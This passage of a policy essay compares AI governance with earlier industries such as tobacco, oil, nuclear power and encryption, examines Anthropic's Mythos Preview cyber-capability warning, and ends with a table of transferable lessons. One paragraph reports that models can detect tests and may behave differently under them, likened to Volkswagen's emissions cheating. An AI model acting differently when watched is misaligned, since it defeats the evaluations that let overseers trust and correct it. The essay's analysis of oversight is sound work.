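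The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $220 million. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. Counting only money, and assuming that the vaccine would have prevented all the losses, the programme was worth its cost if the chance of a similar pandemic was above:

0.22 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 6%

Ford's advisers had reasons to think the chance was higher than that, so the programme may have been a sensible bet even though it proved unnecessary. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others feared they could not distribute it in time. Governments face a similar choice with AI, since some precautions can wait for more evidence but others would come too late if delayed.

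### How the choice of cases changes the lesson

Bommasani and colleagues drew their main lessons for California from tobacco, oil and the internet. They concluded from the tobacco case that companies should have to disclose what they know, and from the oil case that outsiders should check it. Researchers at ExxonMobil had modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence.

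This argument is only partly convincing, because they also say the company's findings matched those of academics. Governments therefore already had much of the evidence and did not act on it. Still, an oil company would have found it harder to dismiss its own figures than an academic's.

Vermeer looked instead at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. Vermeer's lessons are about agreeing on norms, controlling physical materials, and cooperation between government and industry, because none of these histories centres on a company that hid evidence of harm.

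Vermeer uses encryption to warn against restricting a technology too much. Until the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Determined users obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Manufacturers also built weaker "export-grade" encryption into their products, which researchers linked to security flaws as late as 2023. Early governance of genetic engineering went better. Scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on how to resume them safely. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, despite official rules and public warnings from other scientists.

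Writers can also draw opposite lessons from the same case. Vermeer suggests that the early internet may be the best example of governance led by the private sector, because the American government paid for much of the research and let engineers make the decisions. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses the internet and aviation to argue for industry initiative and light rules. Bommasani and colleagues focus on the internet's poor security. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected computers within a day, yet the underlying weaknesses remained. The lesson depends on whether a writer is trying to explain the internet's strong record on innovation or its poor record on security.

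People tend to choose a precedent that resembles the danger they have in mind. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024) warns of advertising, surveillance and monopoly. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares monitoring AI models in use with checking bank transactions, collecting reports of drugs' side effects and reporting problems in aviation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) combines several comparisons. It recommends strict safety rules for risks like those of nuclear technology, and audits and competition policy for the concentration of power that it compares with the Industrial Revolution.

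Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that authors often chose it because of the scale of the possible harm. Hatz argues that a comparison between very different technologies can still be useful, because it can supply concepts, reveal what would not work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, inspectors can count uranium far more easily than copies of a program, which is a good reason not to copy nuclear inspections directly. But anyone who wants to copy a policy needs to check that AI shares the feature the policy relies on.

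### Developers who warn about their own products

AI developers often say publicly that their product is dangerous, whereas cigarette companies denied that theirs was. This difference seems to count strongly against the tobacco comparison, unless the AI warnings are a form of advertising. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether they are.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was a leap forward in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in usage credits to secure their own systems.

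Some people accepted the warning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Others suspected exaggeration. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin put the chance at 50%.

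Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the public evidence on the two abilities. It combined about 15 benchmarks for exploiting known weaknesses and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious software flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a software library that experts and AI tools had already checked heavily. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that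 its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. However, Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports that the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly what one would expect from its size and date but had still crossed a dangerous threshold. Even a steady trend can reach a point where defenders have to change what they do.

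Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about exploits but less certain about discovery. It was probably both candid and good marketing. The company gave up sales by restricting the model, which a firm interested only in publicity might not have done, but the warning also advertised what the model could do. Other developers had the same incentive to advertise their models, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that several leading companies made similar announcements.

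The Mythos case weakens the assumption that AI developers will hide their most dramatic hazards, as tobacco companies hid theirs. It offers little evidence about slow harms, which have no sales value. It also strengthens the argument for outside checks, since a company can exaggerate a danger as well as play it down. Separating the stronger part of Anthropic's claim from the weaker one required independent analysts.

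### Speed, uncertainty and other differences

Even the shortest lag in the older industries, two years for thalidomide, would be a long time in AI. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still listed hacking with AI among the risks with growing but unclear evidence. Ten months later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated hacking with AI as largely hypothetical in 2025 but discussed real incidents in 2026.

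This speed strengthens the case for rules designed to collect evidence rather than set detailed technical limits. Dave and colleagues point out that it also means testing before release has to keep changing. But speed helps in one respect, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, whereas lead from exhaust fumes stayed in the soil for decades.

The AI harms that worry many experts most, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help, have not happened. This makes a false alarm more likely than it was for cigarettes in 1964, when researchers could count smokers' deaths. It also makes waiting more dangerous, because the first conclusive evidence might be an irreversible disaster. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people could predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. This example is of limited help for AI, because physicists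 could calculate the explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a future AI model will do.

Because an AI model has many uses, drug-style approval is difficult and the model's behaviour is hard to predict. Dave and colleagues note that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about a clinical trial's outcome or a plane's airworthiness.

Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, whereas a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. If a model can detect tests, a single test before sale is less useful and monitoring afterwards is more useful.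 Excessive regulation also does more harm when a technology has many uses, because a restriction aimed at hackers may also affect doctors and teachers.

People can quit smoking but cannot opt out of a society that AI has changed, and Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between AI and both tobacco and seat belts. AI is closer in this respect to leaded petrol and PFAS, whose harms also fell on people who had not bought the products and could not be prevented by warning customers. National rules may also achieve less for AI than they did for pesticides or building safety, because computing technology crosses borders easily.

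Governments taxed cigarettes but did not need them for defence, whereas they want frontier AI for intelligence and military work. Encryption and nuclear technology are therefore closer precedents. A government that wants a technology has good reason to hire experts and demand access to it, which narrows the gap between what the government knows and what the developer knows. But it may also keep hazards secret or be lenient with a valued supplier. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Its conflicting roles are an argument for giving AI safety decisions to a body that does not also buy or use the models for defence.

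### Critics on both sides

Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry. Guest sees no reason to assume that AI is different from industries that lied to sell their products, and much evidence that the AI industry is knowingly misleading the public. Guest recommends the European Environment Agency's case studies as background, but most of them are about warnings that governments wrongly ignored, so they can't show whether a new industry is lying. Showing that would take evidence about the AI companies themselves, such as the conflicts of interest in research funding that Guest also describes.

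Other critics think the comparison presumes guilt. Some commenters on a draft of the California report objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, because they publish safety reports and invite outside testing. This is true of the leading developers, although cigarette companies also promised in 1954 to cooperate with public health officials. Regulators can oversee AI companies without judging their motives, just as most companies have their accounts audited without being accused of fraud.

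People who worry about losing AI's benefits can point to food irradiation, which kills bacteria and is one of the four confirmed false alarms. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers, and one official analysis estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice the costs. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could achieve much of the same result. Some uses of AI may have no such substitute, so a similar mistake with AI could do much more harm.

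Other critics think comparisons with consumer products understate the danger. Cigarettes killed people one at a time, and the survivors could study the deaths, sue the companies and change the law. A bad enough AI disaster might not leave that opportunity. If so, it is little comfort that governments eventually dealt with lead, because they acted only after decades of exposure.

These critics often prefer the nuclear comparison, but it also has a sampling problem. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count only ten have ever acquired them. Hatz notes that researchers have only one history to study and can't rerun it to see how much of the low number was due to treaties and how much to luck.

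### Which lessons carry over

The older industries are a better guide to companies' incentives than to the form AI harms will take. Each lesson depends on a different similarity between those industries and AI, so a reader can reject one lesson and still accept the others.

| Lesson from the older industries | Similarity it depends on | Does the similarity hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Require firms to test as well as to publish | A firm can profit from not knowing about a hazard | Mainly for slow harms; leading developers already test for help with weapons |
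| Give researchers money and data that the firm does not control | Outsiders depend on the firm | Yes, especially for closed models |
| Rely on doctors, users and journalists to notice harm | Harm leaves traces outside the firm while there is time to act | For common, visible faults; not for a sudden disaster or most internal models |
| Use lawsuits to obtain evidence and compensation | There is a known victim and a firm that can pay | For individual injuries; not for a catastrophe |
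| Back voluntary codes with inspections and penalties | A firm can gain by breaking its promises | Yes |
| Require reports of near misses | Small failures come before large ones | Probably, though the first disaster could come without one |
| Require approval before sale | The product is stable and testers can measure the harm | Only for a few severe hazards |
| Stop weak national laws from blocking stronger state laws | Firms gain from a single weak rule | Yes |
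| Remove the dangerous part and keep the product | The two can be separated | For some hazards; probably not for hacking ability |
| Apply the same limits to all competitors | A careful firm loses customers to a careless one | Yes, but enforcement across borders is much harder |
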